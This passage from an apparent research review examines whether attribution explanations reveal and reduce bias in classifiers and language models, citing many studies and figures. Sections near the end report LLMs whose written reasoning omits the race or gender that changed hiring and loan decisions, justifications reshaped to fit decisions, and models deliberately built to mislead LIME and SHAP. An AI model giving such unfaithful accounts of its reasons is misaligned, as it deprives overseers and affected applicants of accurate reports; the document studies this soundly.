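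A faithful method should then give "kitchen" a small score, and *GECOBench* would count that as an error. It would also count an error if the classifier ignored "kitchen" but the method highlighted it. The benchmark's correct answers come from the data, so it can't distinguish a biased model from a bad explanation. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that developers face the same difficulty when they debug a model.

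The results don't show how much of the misplaced score fell on stereotyped words. The measure treats "kitchen" like any other unaltered word, and in one published example several methods gave some score to the full stop. The improvement after retraining the embeddings fits the stereotype explanation, but deleting words like "kitchen" and measuring the change in the output would test it directly.

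### Cues that nobody suspects

In these tests the researchers knew which words to check, but an auditor often doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation with images in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate the age of a hand from an X-ray, assess knees and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class. They called a network defective if adding the cue moved more than 85% of other images into that class, and sound if every cue moved fewer than 10%.

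Explanations for images are heat maps, which colour pixels instead of words. The researchers compared maps with a similarity index on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. For defective networks and images with the tag, maps from the four gradient-based methods scored 0.47 to 0.88 against an ideal map that marked only the tag. The methods could therefore find a visible cue when the image contained it, but none reliably found the blur.

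The methods also produced false positives. When the researchers added the tag to images and gave them to non-defective networks, which ignored it, the maps still had a similarity of 0.41 to 0.81 to the tag-only map. For dog breeds, the plain gradient's maps were slightly more similar to the tag-only map for the non-defective network (0.76) than for the defective one (0.71).

An investigator who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without it. On such images, the maps for the defective and sound networks had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert anyone. But this similarity is weak on their own scale, so the maps did differ.

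Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, criticised this measure as hard to interpret and replaced the human investigator with a second network. For each cue, they trained 100 defective and 100 sound networks on simple images of shapes, then trained the second network to tell from a single heat map which kind had produced it. On new networks it was right 72% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On images from the affected class that lacked the cue, it was right 84% to 90% of the time. The maps therefore contained information about the hidden cue, but Cardozo and colleagues think people often can't see it. An auditor with only one classifier also lacks the defective and sound networks needed to train the second network.

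Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. The median rating for the defective classifier was 4 without explanations and 3 with heat maps. The heat-map rating stayed at 3 when the researchers warned participants about possible spurious cues. Only participants who received both the warning and a different kind of explanation, which scored named concepts such as the tag, rejected the classifier, with a median rating of 2.

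The figures don't transfer to text, because the index compares pictures and a reader can recognise a highlighted word more easily than a patch of pixels. Auditors of text classifiers still have to choose what to inspect, though. If "women's college" lowers the log-odds for "surgeon", an auditor can see it highlighted only in a biography that mentions a women's college. Text also has cues that, like the blur, no single highlight marks, such as a missing "is" in African American English or many words that are each weakly associated with a group. Bastings and colleagues' precision figures come only from classifiers that used the planted tokens, so they don't cover false alarms.

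### Explanations that are better for one gender

Explanations can differ in quality between texts about women and texts about men, so an auditor who compares the highlights for female and male surgeons could mistake such a difference for bias in the classifier. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, applied six attribution methods to five language models, including BERT and GPT-2, on three tasks. The first was identifying gender in the *GECOBench* sentences, using only the female and male versions. The second was recognising gender stereotypes in sentence pairs such as "As a woman CFO, she cut budgets ruthlessly" and its male version. The third was predicting reoffending from criminal records rewritten as text.

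The researchers used seven measures of quality. Four measure faithfulness, for example by how much the probability falls when the highest-scoring tokens are removed. Two measure how few tokens receive most of the score, and one measures how much the scores change after a slight change to the input. They trained each model five times. Of the 5,040 comparisons, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference between female and male texts, and 54.8% showed a difference of at least 0.2 standard deviations, a size usually considered small. Across methods, the share of comparisons with a difference this large ranged from 49% for integrated gradients to 60% for a variant of it.

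The differences sometimes favored women. In BERT and GPT-2 models trained from scratch on the *GECOBench* sentences, explanations of female sentences did better on one faithfulness measure. More than 80% of the runs with these models showed a significant difference. Because the models were trained only on balanced data, Dhaini and colleagues conclude that the explanation methods contribute to the disparity.

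But balanced data doesn't guarantee a symmetrical model. A network can learn to detect "she" and "her" and classify everything else as male. Deleting the top words would then lower its confidence in a female sentence but not in a male one, even if the method explained both decisions correctly. Whether the model or the method is responsible, an auditor can't assume highlights are equally reliable for women and men.

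### Models that predict alike

Two classifiers can make nearly the same predictions even if one relies on a surgeon's experience and the other on her gender. Highlights would be most useful if readers could use them to tell such models apart. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) argued in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* that ground-truth tests can work against this. (A Rashomon set is a group of models that perform about equally well.) If a test has the same correct answer for every model, methods score better on it by giving every model the same explanation.

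The objection applies to *GECOBench*, which marks the same words as correct for every version of BERT. It applies less to tests that use planted tokens, because Bastings and colleagues confirmed that each trained model used those tokens.

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) introduced a test called AXE. Suppose an explanation ranks gender as the most important feature in a model's decision on a loan applicant. AXE finds the applicants in the data who are most similar to this one in gender alone, and predicts the model's decision on this applicant from its decisions on them. It repeats this for every applicant, using the top feature in each one's explanation. The explanations' score is the share of predictions that match the model's decisions. AXE can also use several top features at once. It needs no correct explanation fixed in advance and no artificial inputs.

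AXE was tested on models that other researchers had designed to use race or gender while leading LIME and SHAP to highlight a harmless decoy feature instead. For a credit model that favoured men, AXE scored an explanation naming gender at 1.00 and one naming the decoy at 0.68. A common alternative, which alters the top feature and measures how much the output changes, scored the decoy explanation higher, at 0.148 to 0.032. Across ten such models, AXE always scored the true explanation higher, while two tests based on altering features were wrong in half of their comparisons.

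Rawal and colleagues wrote the competing explanations by hand and used only tabular data, so they tested ways of judging explanations, not the highlights a method would produce for a text. Like *Rule of Thumb*, AXE rewards features that predict the model's output, whether or not the model uses them.

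## How well do word scores pick out biased predictions?

An auditor may have thousands of predictions to check and no time to read the highlights for each. Software could sort the predictions by the score the explanation method gives a group word such as "black" or "she", so that the auditor reads only those at the top. This works only if high scores correlate with biased predictions. Tests with planted cues don't establish this, because a method can find the word that decides a label without showing how the classifier would have treated another group.

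Wang and colleagues tested the idea on two collections of online comments, Civil Comments and Jigsaw. They kept comments containing words for a race (Black or white), a gender (female or male) or a religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). They dropped comments with slurs, since a slur can be a legitimate reason to call a comment toxic. They trained BERT and its variant RoBERTa to label the comments toxic or harmless, and prompted three small language models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) to answer yes or no when asked whether a comment was toxic.

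The word scores came from 16 variants of 11 attribution methods. Some variants of the gradient methods differ only in whether they take the mean or the norm.

A comment can contain several group words, so the researchers took the score furthest from zero and called it the sensitive token reliance:

$$R(x,c) = a^c_{j^*}, \qquad j^* = \arg\max_{j \in S(x)} |a^c_j|$$

Here $S(x)$ is the set of listed group words in comment $x$, and $a^c_j$ is the score of word $j$ for label $c$. If "black" has a score of −0.1 and "African" has a score of +0.3, the reliance is +0.3.

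They compared this number with the comment's individual unfairness, which is the effect of swapping in another group's words. For each group and each predicted label, they calculated the correlation between the two across comments, then averaged the absolute values.

### Which scores tracked unfairness

The table shows results for race in Civil Comments. "Drop", a common measure of faithfulness, is the average fall in the predicted probability, in percentage points, when the researchers mask the highest-scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

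| Method | BERT: correlation | BERT: drop | Qwen3-4B: correlation | Qwen3-4B: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, sign removed | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 22.48 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 13.16 | 0.27 | 20.05 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 4.50 | 0.14 | 10.34 |
| Integrated gradients, norm | 0.57 | 4.81 | 0.25 | 12.33 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 10.68 | 0.04 | 14.21 |
| Gradient, norm | 0.50 | 4.82 | 0.32 | 12.30 |
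| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 11.41 |
| Input-times-gradient, norm | 0.49 | 4.89 | 0.32 | 12.35 |
| Input-times-gradient, mean | 0.30 | 7.44 | 0.17 | 9.99 |
| DecompX | 0.40 | 16.08 | – | – |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 5.99 | 0.02 | 11.49 |

KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP that samples deletions, and DecompX follows each token's share of the vectors through BERT's layers. Occlusion and the norms did well across most models and kinds of bias, so Wang and colleagues recommend them. But the best correlation for Qwen3-4B is only 0.32, so the scores account for about a tenth of the variation in unfairness, compared with over two fifths for the best method on BERT.

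The most faithful method is not the best at detecting unfairness. For BERT, DecompX has the largest drop in the faithfulness test, but its reliance scores correlate less with unfairness than those of attention, whose drop is less than a third as large. Integrated gradients is more faithful with the mean than with the norm, yet the norm detects unfairness better in both models. Wang and colleagues give two reasons. The faithfulness test covers all the words in a comment, while the reliance score covers only group words. The faithfulness test also masks words, while the unfairness measure swaps them.

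The sign of a score probably matters too. Masking words lowers the probability of a label only if those words supported it, so a faithful method must distinguish words that support the label from words that oppose it. But individual unfairness is an absolute value. If "black" raises the probability of "toxic" by 10 points in one comment and lowers it by 10 in another, and "white" has no effect, both predictions are equally unfair. A signed score gives "black" opposite values in the two comments, while a norm gives it the same value in both.

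### Choosing a model and training a fairer one

A developer might also use the scores to choose the fairest of several models. Wang and colleagues tested this with seven versions of each trained classifier and four versions of each prompted model. One version of each classifier was trained on extra comments with the group words swapped, and one version of each prompted model was told not to rely on stereotypes. They ranked the versions by average reliance on group words in a validation set of 200 to 500 comments, then compared that ranking with individual unfairness on the test set.

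No attribution method ranked the versions reliably. Measuring individual unfairness on the validation comments worked better, and for the prompted models it gave the same ranking as the test set. Differences in reliance between groups did not predict differences in error rates, but neither did the error rates on the validation set.

The researchers suspect that debiasing changes the scores, which makes them hard to compare across models. A gradient of 0.2 may be large in one network and small in another. Scores within one network are still comparable, which would explain why they can rank predictions but not models.

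In a third experiment, they used the scores during training. They added a penalty for reliance on group words to the usual training objective:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{debias}}$$

The larger $\alpha$ is, the more the classifier gains by giving those words low scores. The value of $\alpha$ was chosen based on both accuracy and fairness on the validation set. The penalty consistently narrowed the gap between groups in the share of toxic comments that the classifier missed. On other measures, the benefit depended on the kind of bias and the attribution method.

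The results for race with integrated gradients show the trade-off. In the version of BERT that the researchers selected for a small gap in missed toxic comments, that gap fell from 8.85 to 2.14 percentage points, and accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. But in the version they selected for a small gap in false alarms, that gap rose from 1.04 to 3.34 points.

Combining the penalty with swapped or rebalanced training data reduced average individual unfairness for race to between 0.000 and 0.012 points with one variant of input-times-gradient. Wang and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and do not report accuracy, which matters because a classifier that gave every comment the same probability would also have an individual unfairness of 0.

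Training a model to give group words low scores might hide its bias rather than reduce it. The researchers therefore repeated the detection test on versions of BERT trained with the penalty for race. Occlusion and most of the norms tracked unfairness about as well as before. Attention did much worse, especially when the penalty was based on attention, and integrated gradients did worse after a gradient-based penalty. An auditor should therefore avoid the scoring method that the developer used in the penalty.

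This reassurance applies to software that ranks predictions. The penalty makes the scores of group words smaller overall, but a ranking can stay the same because it depends only on which scores are larger than others. Someone reading a single highlighted comment, however, sees "black" faintly highlighted and has no other comments to compare it with.

### How much of the correlation is built in

The detection test has a circular element. Wang and colleagues measured unfairness by swapping words on a list and then examined the scores of words on the same list. For a comment with one group word $w$ and a replacement $w'$, the occlusion score and individual unfairness are

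$$s_w = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus w}), \qquad IU = |f(x) - f(x_{w \to w'})|$$

where $f$ is the probability of the predicted label. Both start from the same prediction and remove the same word. If the replacement affected the classifier no more than a gap does, the size of the occlusion score would equal the unfairness in every comment. The correlation with sign removed would then be 1 for any classifier.

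The occlusion score and the unfairness can differ. If a classifier treats any mention of race as a sign of toxicity, "black" and "white" might each add 20 points to the probability, so the occlusion score is 20 but the unfairness is 0. If "black" has no effect and "white" lowers the probability, the score for "black" is 0 but the comment still counts as unfair. The low correlations for KernelSHAP and the gradient's mean also show that a method can fail the test. Still, a good result would be stronger evidence if something other than a swap had identified the biased predictions.

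The classifier's confidence may also inflate the correlation. With $z$ for the log-odds, the gradient of the probability $p$ is

$$\nabla_{e_i} p = p(1-p)\,\nabla_{e_i} z$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. Suppose swapping "black" for "white" lowers the log-odds by 0.2 in every comment. An uncertain prediction then falls from 50% to 45%, and a confident one from 99% to 98.8%. Both the gradient and the unfairness are about 25 times larger for the uncertain prediction, although the classifier relies on the word equally in both. Scores for an irrelevant word such as "the" could correlate with unfairness for the same reason, and Wang and colleagues don't report checking this. Confidence can't be the whole explanation, because attention weights don't contain this factor and still had a correlation of 0.62 for BERT. For Qwen3-4B, the correlation for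 attention was only 0.14, so confidence may matter more for that model.

The test's largest gap is that swapping the listed words leaves proxies in the comment. If a classifier ignores "Muslim" but penalises "hijab", and "hijab" is not on the list, the measured unfairness and the reliance on "Muslim" are both 0, so the two measures agree perfectly even though both miss the bias.

Wang and colleagues recognise that nobody can list every relevant word, so they tested a shorter list. They measured unfairness by swapping 222 words for each gender, but examined the scores of only five pronouns, "he", "him", "his", "she" and "her". Detection was almost as good as with the full list. This removes part of the circularity, because the swap now changes words whose scores the researchers ignore. But the pronouns are still among the swapped words, and every word on the full list marks a gender and has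 a counterpart for the other gender. The test therefore provides little evidence about words such as "softball" or "nursing", which the swap would leave in place because they have no obvious counterpart.

The other checks extend the result but don't address this problem. Occlusion and the norms also tracked unfairness when Llama and Qwen3-4B judged the sentiment of 1,000 tweets about men and women, and occlusion did so in two models that hadn't had the usual training to follow human values.

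If an auditor has a list of words to swap, the scores add little. For two groups, a swap requires only one more prediction and gives the individual unfairness directly. Occlusion requires a prediction for every token in a comment and took 4.2 seconds per comment with Qwen3-4B. Word scores would be most useful for finding words that nobody has listed, but the experiments did not test that.

### Asking people and language models

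In a small study, Wang and colleagues also showed annotators 48 comments about race that BERT or Qwen3-4B had labelled correctly. The annotators looked at highlights from several methods and rated from 1 to 5 how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. The ratings correlated with individual unfairness at 0.43 for occlusion with the sign removed, 0.40 for attention and 0.34 for ordinary occlusion. The correlations for input-times-gradient were lower, at 0.12 for the norm and −0.08 for the mean.

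The annotators found attention the hardest to interpret and the norm of input-times-gradient the easiest, though the latter did not help them most. Four of the six said that highlights without a direction made bias easier to detect. With 48 comments, a correlation of 0.43 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.6. Nobody rated the predictions without seeing highlights, so some of the correlation may come from reading the comments themselves.

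A developer could use a language model to judge whether a prediction was biased instead of computing scores. Wang and colleagues tried this with the 4,000 predictions that Qwen3-4B had made on comments about race. In one version, they asked the judge whether stereotypes or biases related to race had influenced the prediction. In the other, they asked it for the five or ten words that had mattered most and checked whether these included a racial word. The last two columns give average individual unfairness in percentage points.

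| Judge and question | Flagged | Not flagged | Unfairness if flagged | Unfairness if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B: was it biased? | 86 | 3,914 | 0.065 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3-4B: name five words | 2,063 | 1,904 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B: was it biased? | 399 | 3,601 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B: name five words | 2,153 | 1,843 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Top half by gradient norm | 2,000 | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

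Qwen3-4B did worse than chance when asked directly. The few predictions it flagged were almost unaffected by a swap, and in all of them it had classified the comment as toxic. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, did better. Both did much worse than the gradient's norm: the half of predictions with the largest norms contained 98% of the measured unfairness.

The comparison favours the gradient, though, because the software that ranked the comments had the list of racial words and access to the network, while the judge had only the text. The measures also define bias differently. Changing "black" to "white" may move a probability by five points without changing the answer, and the judge's verdict that race did not influence the answer is then right in the ordinary sense. If confidence inflates the gradient's results, it also inflates them in this comparison.

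Newer judge models can correct some of their own biases. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had three leading models criticise their own earlier judgments, which improved results in 20 of 21 combinations of model and bias. But these were biases in grading answers, such as favouring invented citations, confident phrasing or neat formatting. It is easier to notice a fake citation than to notice that a comment would have scored differently if it had mentioned another group.

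### When the classifier writes out its reasons

The prompted models in Wang and colleagues' study answered only yes or no. Many current models first write a chain of thought, step-by-step reasoning that leads to the answer. The researchers excluded chains of thought because the word scores then fell mainly on the reasoning instead of the comment.

The reason lies in how language models write. They produce one token at a time, and each depends on the input $x$ and on everything written so far:

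$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If a model screening a résumé writes "limited leadership experience" and then "No", that phrase is the most direct cause of the "No". The candidate's name may have led the model to write the phrase, but a method that explains only the final token attributes the "No" to the phrase. For models that read both images and text, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) therefore separates the input's direct contribution from its contribution through the model's reasoning.

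Another solution is to explain the reasoning and the answer together. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, keep the model's response fixed and compare its log-probability under the original prompt $x$ and under a prompt $x_0$ in which a neutral token replaces the words of interest:

$$\Delta F = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x_0, y_{<t}) = \sum_i A_i$$

The method divides the difference among the words, and $A_i$ is the share of word $i$. A positive share means the word made the response more likely. In one deletion test on 13 tasks that required finding facts or reasoning about them, DeltaTrace did best of seven methods on ten.

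Liang and colleagues did not test the word scores on biased decisions, where the scores might still mislead. A written justification mostly discusses qualifications, and the résumé words that describe those qualifications make the justification's sentences more likely. Those words could receive most of the score even if the candidate's name tipped the decision.

The chain of thought is also an explanation, and is easier to read than highlighted words. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) examined whether it reveals bias in hiring. They gave language models real résumés from information technology, changed the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination.

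With a simple prompt, four open models showed almost no bias. The researchers then added the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the difference between Black and white candidates rose from 2 percentage points to 11 in one of the models, Mistral Small 24B. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed differences of 6 to 9 points. Having these commercial models reason first removed the difference, but it returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

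Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The bias remained after the researchers deleted Meta's remarks about diversity. An auditor who expects "she" to count against a candidate could therefore misread a highlight on the word when it counted in her favour.

The researchers searched the written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o read it, and found no mention of race or gender. They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which was specially trained to reason, in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 résumés, changing the name changed the decision, but the reasoning still never mentioned the candidate's race or gender.

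#### Race inferred from a college

Karvonen and Marks also removed the names from the résumés and added one line to each, stating membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory, where most students are not Black.

A highlight could mark "Howard", but it couldn't show whether the model was responding to race, prestige or location. Karvonen and Marks found better evidence inside the models. They took texts with Black-coded and white-coded names from a separate, artificial dataset and calculated the difference between the models' average internal representations of the two. This difference gives a direction for race at each layer, and they did the same for gender. During each prediction, they then changed every token's vector $v$ to

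$$v' = v - \sum_d \big(\langle v, u_d \rangle - b_d\big)\, u_d$$

Here $u_d$ is the direction for race or gender, $\langle v, u_d \rangle$ is the token's position along it, and $b_d$ is the midpoint between the two groups. The change moves every token to the midpoint, so the model can't use that direction to tell the groups apart.

In the open models, this usually reduced the differences in interview rates to less than one percentage point and always to less than 2.5. It also reduced the preference for the historically Black colleges, even though the researchers had found the race direction using names alone. This suggests that the models had converted the college into information about race. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

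### Searching for reasons that go unmentioned

Karvonen and Marks knew which attributes to test, but *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for them. A language model reads 30 sample cases and suggests attributes that might affect the decision, without seeing any decisions. For each attribute, it writes two versions of many cases, such as one with a formal tone and one with an informal tone. The software then counts how often the tested model's decision flips in each direction. An attribute counts as an unmentioned bias if one direction is significantly more common and the tested model's reasoning cites the attribute in no more than 30% of the flipped cases.

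They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, using Karvonen and Marks's résumés for the hiring task. In hiring, five models had an unmentioned bias in favour of women, and five had one in favour of candidates with Black-sounding names. The effects were about 3 to 5 percentage points, smaller than in the earlier study. The search also found biases based on features that no list of group words would include. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 approved loan applications 3 to 5 points more often when the applications showed good English or had a formal tone, either of which could be a proxy for national origin or class.

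A model's stated reasoning can change to fit its decision. Adding a sentence about a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, but its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the flipped cases. For one applicant, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious obstacle in one version and as acceptable in the other. Each justification looks sensible on its own, so a reader would have to compare the two to notice the inconsistency.

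However, models sometimes do mention protected attributes. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned a race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions, Grok cited demographics as an argument for an applicant, while in loans it noted them and called them irrelevant. Many other significant effects, including some for gender and race, did not count as unmentioned biases because the models discussed them. Karvonen and Marks's finding of no mentions therefore doesn't hold for every model and setting.

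Arcuschin and colleagues tested the method by instructing a model to apply particular biases either secretly or openly. The search found 85% of the secret biases and correctly excluded all the open ones. But it checks for mentions of the attribute itself, so it misses reasoning that cites a proxy. A model that rejects a woman because of her "caregiving background" would be counted as not mentioning gender, although a careful reader might notice the connection.

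### Résumés without names

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, studied proxies of this kind in Singapore. They took 100 anonymous résumés and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women in four ethnic groups, producing 4,000 versions with identical qualifications. Then they had 18 language models compare or score these versions.

When asked, the models could identify the group almost perfectly. They could infer ethnicity from languages alone, and gender from several clues combined. The figures below are for Gemini 3 Flash, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

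| Information added to the résumé | Score for identifying gender |
|---|---|
| Languages | 0.47 |
| Languages, activities | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | 0.86 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering, hobbies | 0.98 |

Résumés with details typical of Chinese and Caucasian men generally did best, while those with details typical of Malay and Indian candidates did worst. Some details may be relevant to a job. For example, a robotics club could indicate technical interest. But no job required a particular language, and when the researchers changed only the language stated on the résumé, the version with the Chinese-associated language still won most often in all four models they tested.

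Asking the models for a short justification before the decision did not reliably reduce the gap between the best-treated and worst-treated groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap rose from 0.065 to 0.072 in direct comparisons and from 0.063 to 0.072 in scoring. Some models improved and others got worse, with no significant overall trend. Tan and colleagues deliberately used stereotypical details, so the gaps show how the models react to strong clues, not how often real applicants are harmed.

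The direction of the bias differs from that in Karvonen and Marks's study, where models favoured women and Black candidates. It can also change as developers release new models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared 14 models from GPT-3.5 onwards, each on 24,024 pairs of applications, and found that racial bias had reversed direction across generations. Only one model favoured white-coded names, and it also favoured male-coded ones. An auditor who has learned which highlighted words to worry about in one model may therefore have to work this out again for the next.

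## Does removing or penalising the highlighted words make a classifier fairer?

Suppose a developer sees from the highlights in a few hundred biographies that "she" and "husband" often count against "surgeon". The developer can delete these words or replace them with a neutral token, then retrain the classifier on the altered texts. This extends scrubbing from pronouns and names to any word with a suspicious score. The developer can instead leave the texts unchanged and penalise high scores for these words during training, as Wang and colleagues did.

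### How the penalty works

Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, had earlier used a penalty that compares each token's score $a_i$ with a target $t_i$:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i (a_i - t_i)^2$$

The target is 0 for words that name a group. For all other words, the target is the word's own score, so they add nothing to the penalty. The factor $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength.

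The effect is easiest to follow in a bag-of-words classifier, where a word's score is its weight $\beta$. With a step size of $\eta$, one training step changes the weight of a listed word to

$$\beta - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial \beta} + 2\lambda\beta\right)$$

In an invented example, "Muslim" has a weight of 2 towards "hateful", "hijab" has a weight of 0, $\lambda$ is 0.1 and $\eta$ is 0.5. The next training comment contains both words and is labelled "hateful". The classifier gives that label a probability of 0.88, so the usual objective raises the weight of every word in the comment by 0.5 × (1 − 0.88), or 0.06. The penalty lowers the weight of "Muslim" by 0.2 but doesn't affect "hijab", which is not on the list of penalised words. "Muslim" now has a weight of 1.86 and "hijab" 0.06. If such comments are common, "hijab" gradually replaces "Muslim" as a signal for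 "hateful", unless enough harmless comments containing "hijab" lower its weight again.

### False alarms about group names

In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) used a penalty to stop BERT from flagging harmless texts that mention groups. They trained it on posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech, and listed 25 words, such as "muslim", "gay" and "women", that had high weights in a bag-of-words classifier.

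The penalty applies to a variant of the occlusion score. A language model repeatedly rewrites the words around "muslim", and the score is the average drop in the log-odds when "muslim" is masked in these versions. Because the score measures what the word contributes regardless of its context, a classifier can still treat the word as part of a hateful phrase with little penalty.

The researchers measured how well the classifier detected hate speech on Gab, using F1, which combines precision with the share of hateful posts found. They also ran it on 12,500 New York Times articles mentioning the listed groups and measured the share it left unflagged, assuming that none of the articles was hateful. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick later repeated most of the experiment in *Reproducibility Report* (2021). The table gives both sets of results as percentages.

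| Repair | Original: F1 | Original: articles | Repeat: F1 | Repeat: articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9 | 77.8 | 60.1 | 70.5 |
| Listed words removed | 63.4 | 89.8 | 57.8 | 84.4 |
| Penalty on ordinary occlusion | 64.1 | 89.4 | 56.5 | 90.2 |
| Penalty on the variant, weak | 69.5 | 83.2 | 64.2 | 74.6 |
| Penalty on the variant, strong | 66.7 | 90.1 | – | – |

In the original study, removing the words prevented many false alarms, but the classifier also missed more hate speech. The strong penalty prevented as many false alarms with a smaller increase in missed hate speech. Results for Gab were broadly similar in the repeat, although they varied by several points between runs. For a second collection, from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, Kennedy and colleagues reported that the strong penalty improved results on news articles from 92.3% to 95.4%. In the repeat, they fell slightly,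 from 91.9% to 90.9%.

Fewer false alarms about groups are a real improvement in outcomes. But the figure combines all the articles, so it doesn't show whether the classifier still flags articles about Muslims more often than articles about women.

Liu and Avci did compare groups. Their penalty lowered the toxicity score of "I am gay" from 0.915 to 0.141 and raised that of "I am straight" from 0.085 to 0.144. On artificial sentences that differed only in the identity term, the penalty reduced a measure of inequality in false-alarm rates from 2.77 to 0.01. Replacing every identity term with the same token reduced it to exactly 0, because the sentences became identical. On ordinary comments, however, that replacement lowered F1 from 0.728 to 0.607, while the penalty raised it to 0.752.

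Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, found that making a classifier blind to identity terms stopped its scores from changing when those terms were swapped. The effects on fairness between groups were less consistent. Like other swap tests, this one can't detect proxies.

### Women on a shortlist

*Addressing Bias in LLMs* (Peña, Fierrez and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest improvement for people. The study used 24,000 synthetic job profiles that combine biographies from *Bias in Bios* with invented qualifications. Each profile has a fair score, based on the qualifications and the type of job, and a biased score that puts women at a disadvantage. The researchers trained a BERT-based system to predict the biased scores, then examined its 500 highest-ranked candidates.

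They used integrated gradients to find the words responsible, taking the 20 highest-scoring tokens from each résumé. They counted these tokens separately by gender and type of job, and kept the 30 most relevant for each of the eight groups. The lists included the pronouns and other words that De-Arteaga and colleagues had scrubbed by hand, but also "husband". In education, "children" appeared on the women's list but not the men's, while "engineering" appeared on the men's. The researchers masked the listed words and the names, then retrained the system on the same biased scores.

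| Training | Women on shortlist | Ratio | Best men found | Best women found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair scores | 51.4% | 0.946 | 76.8% | 79.6% |
| Biased scores | 30.6% | 0.441 | 87.6% | 54.8% |
| Biased scores, words masked | 49.2% | 0.969 | 74.4% | 76.4% |
| Biased scores, adversarial training | 45.8% | 0.845 | 86.4% | 79.6% |

The ratio compares the smaller group on the shortlist with the larger. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of disparate impact. The last two columns show what share of the candidates with the highest fair scores made the shortlist. Masking restored the balance and put more of these candidates on the shortlist overall than the biased system did. With RoBERTa instead of BERT, the ratio rose from 0.493 to 0.961.

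Adversarial training, applied here to the system's internal representation, left a larger imbalance than masking did. But the system then found 83.0% of the best candidates, compared with 75.4% after masking, perhaps because some of the masked words were also useful for judging applicants.

The experiment suits this repair unusually well. The researchers knew that the bias came only from gender, and the fair scores were unrelated to gender. Once a system could no longer detect gender, it therefore had little except qualifications to rank people by. Gender and qualifications may not be as easy to separate in real hiring data. The study also doesn't compare masking with ordinary scrubbing, so it is unclear how much the highlights contributed beyond identifying pronouns and names.

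### When other words take over

*NLPGuard* (Greco, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) automates the removal of protected-attribute words from training data. It averages each word's integrated-gradients scores over many texts and uses GPT-3.5 to classify which of the most influential words refer to a protected attribute. It then deletes either those words or every training text that contains one, and the developer retrains the classifier.

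In a BERT classifier for toxic comments, 93 of the 400 words that counted most towards "toxic" referred to a protected attribute. A ready-made dictionary of 51 terms would have caught only 9 of them. After the researchers deleted the words and retrained, the number fell to 40, and F1 rose from 0.815 to 0.828.

Of those 40 words, 19 were new and 21 had been deleted, but only from the training texts. The 21 deleted words still appeared at prediction time, and BERT may have learned during its pretraining that they resemble insults.

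In a classifier that judged the sentiment of posts about Indian politics, 16 of the 200 most negative words originally referred to a protected attribute. After word deletion, only 2 of those 16 were still among the top 200, but 14 other words that referred to a protected attribute had replaced the rest. A developer who rechecked only the original 16 would have concluded that the problem had nearly disappeared.

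Retraining alone can change which words a classifier uses, so some of this turnover might have happened anyway. The researchers report no comparison with a classifier retrained on unaltered texts. Their procedure also deleted the negative words only from the negative examples. A word that now appears only in neutral and positive texts becomes evidence against "negative", so its disappearance from the list may hide a new bias in the opposite direction. Deleting whole texts worked better here, leaving 8 protected words on the list, 2 of which were there before.

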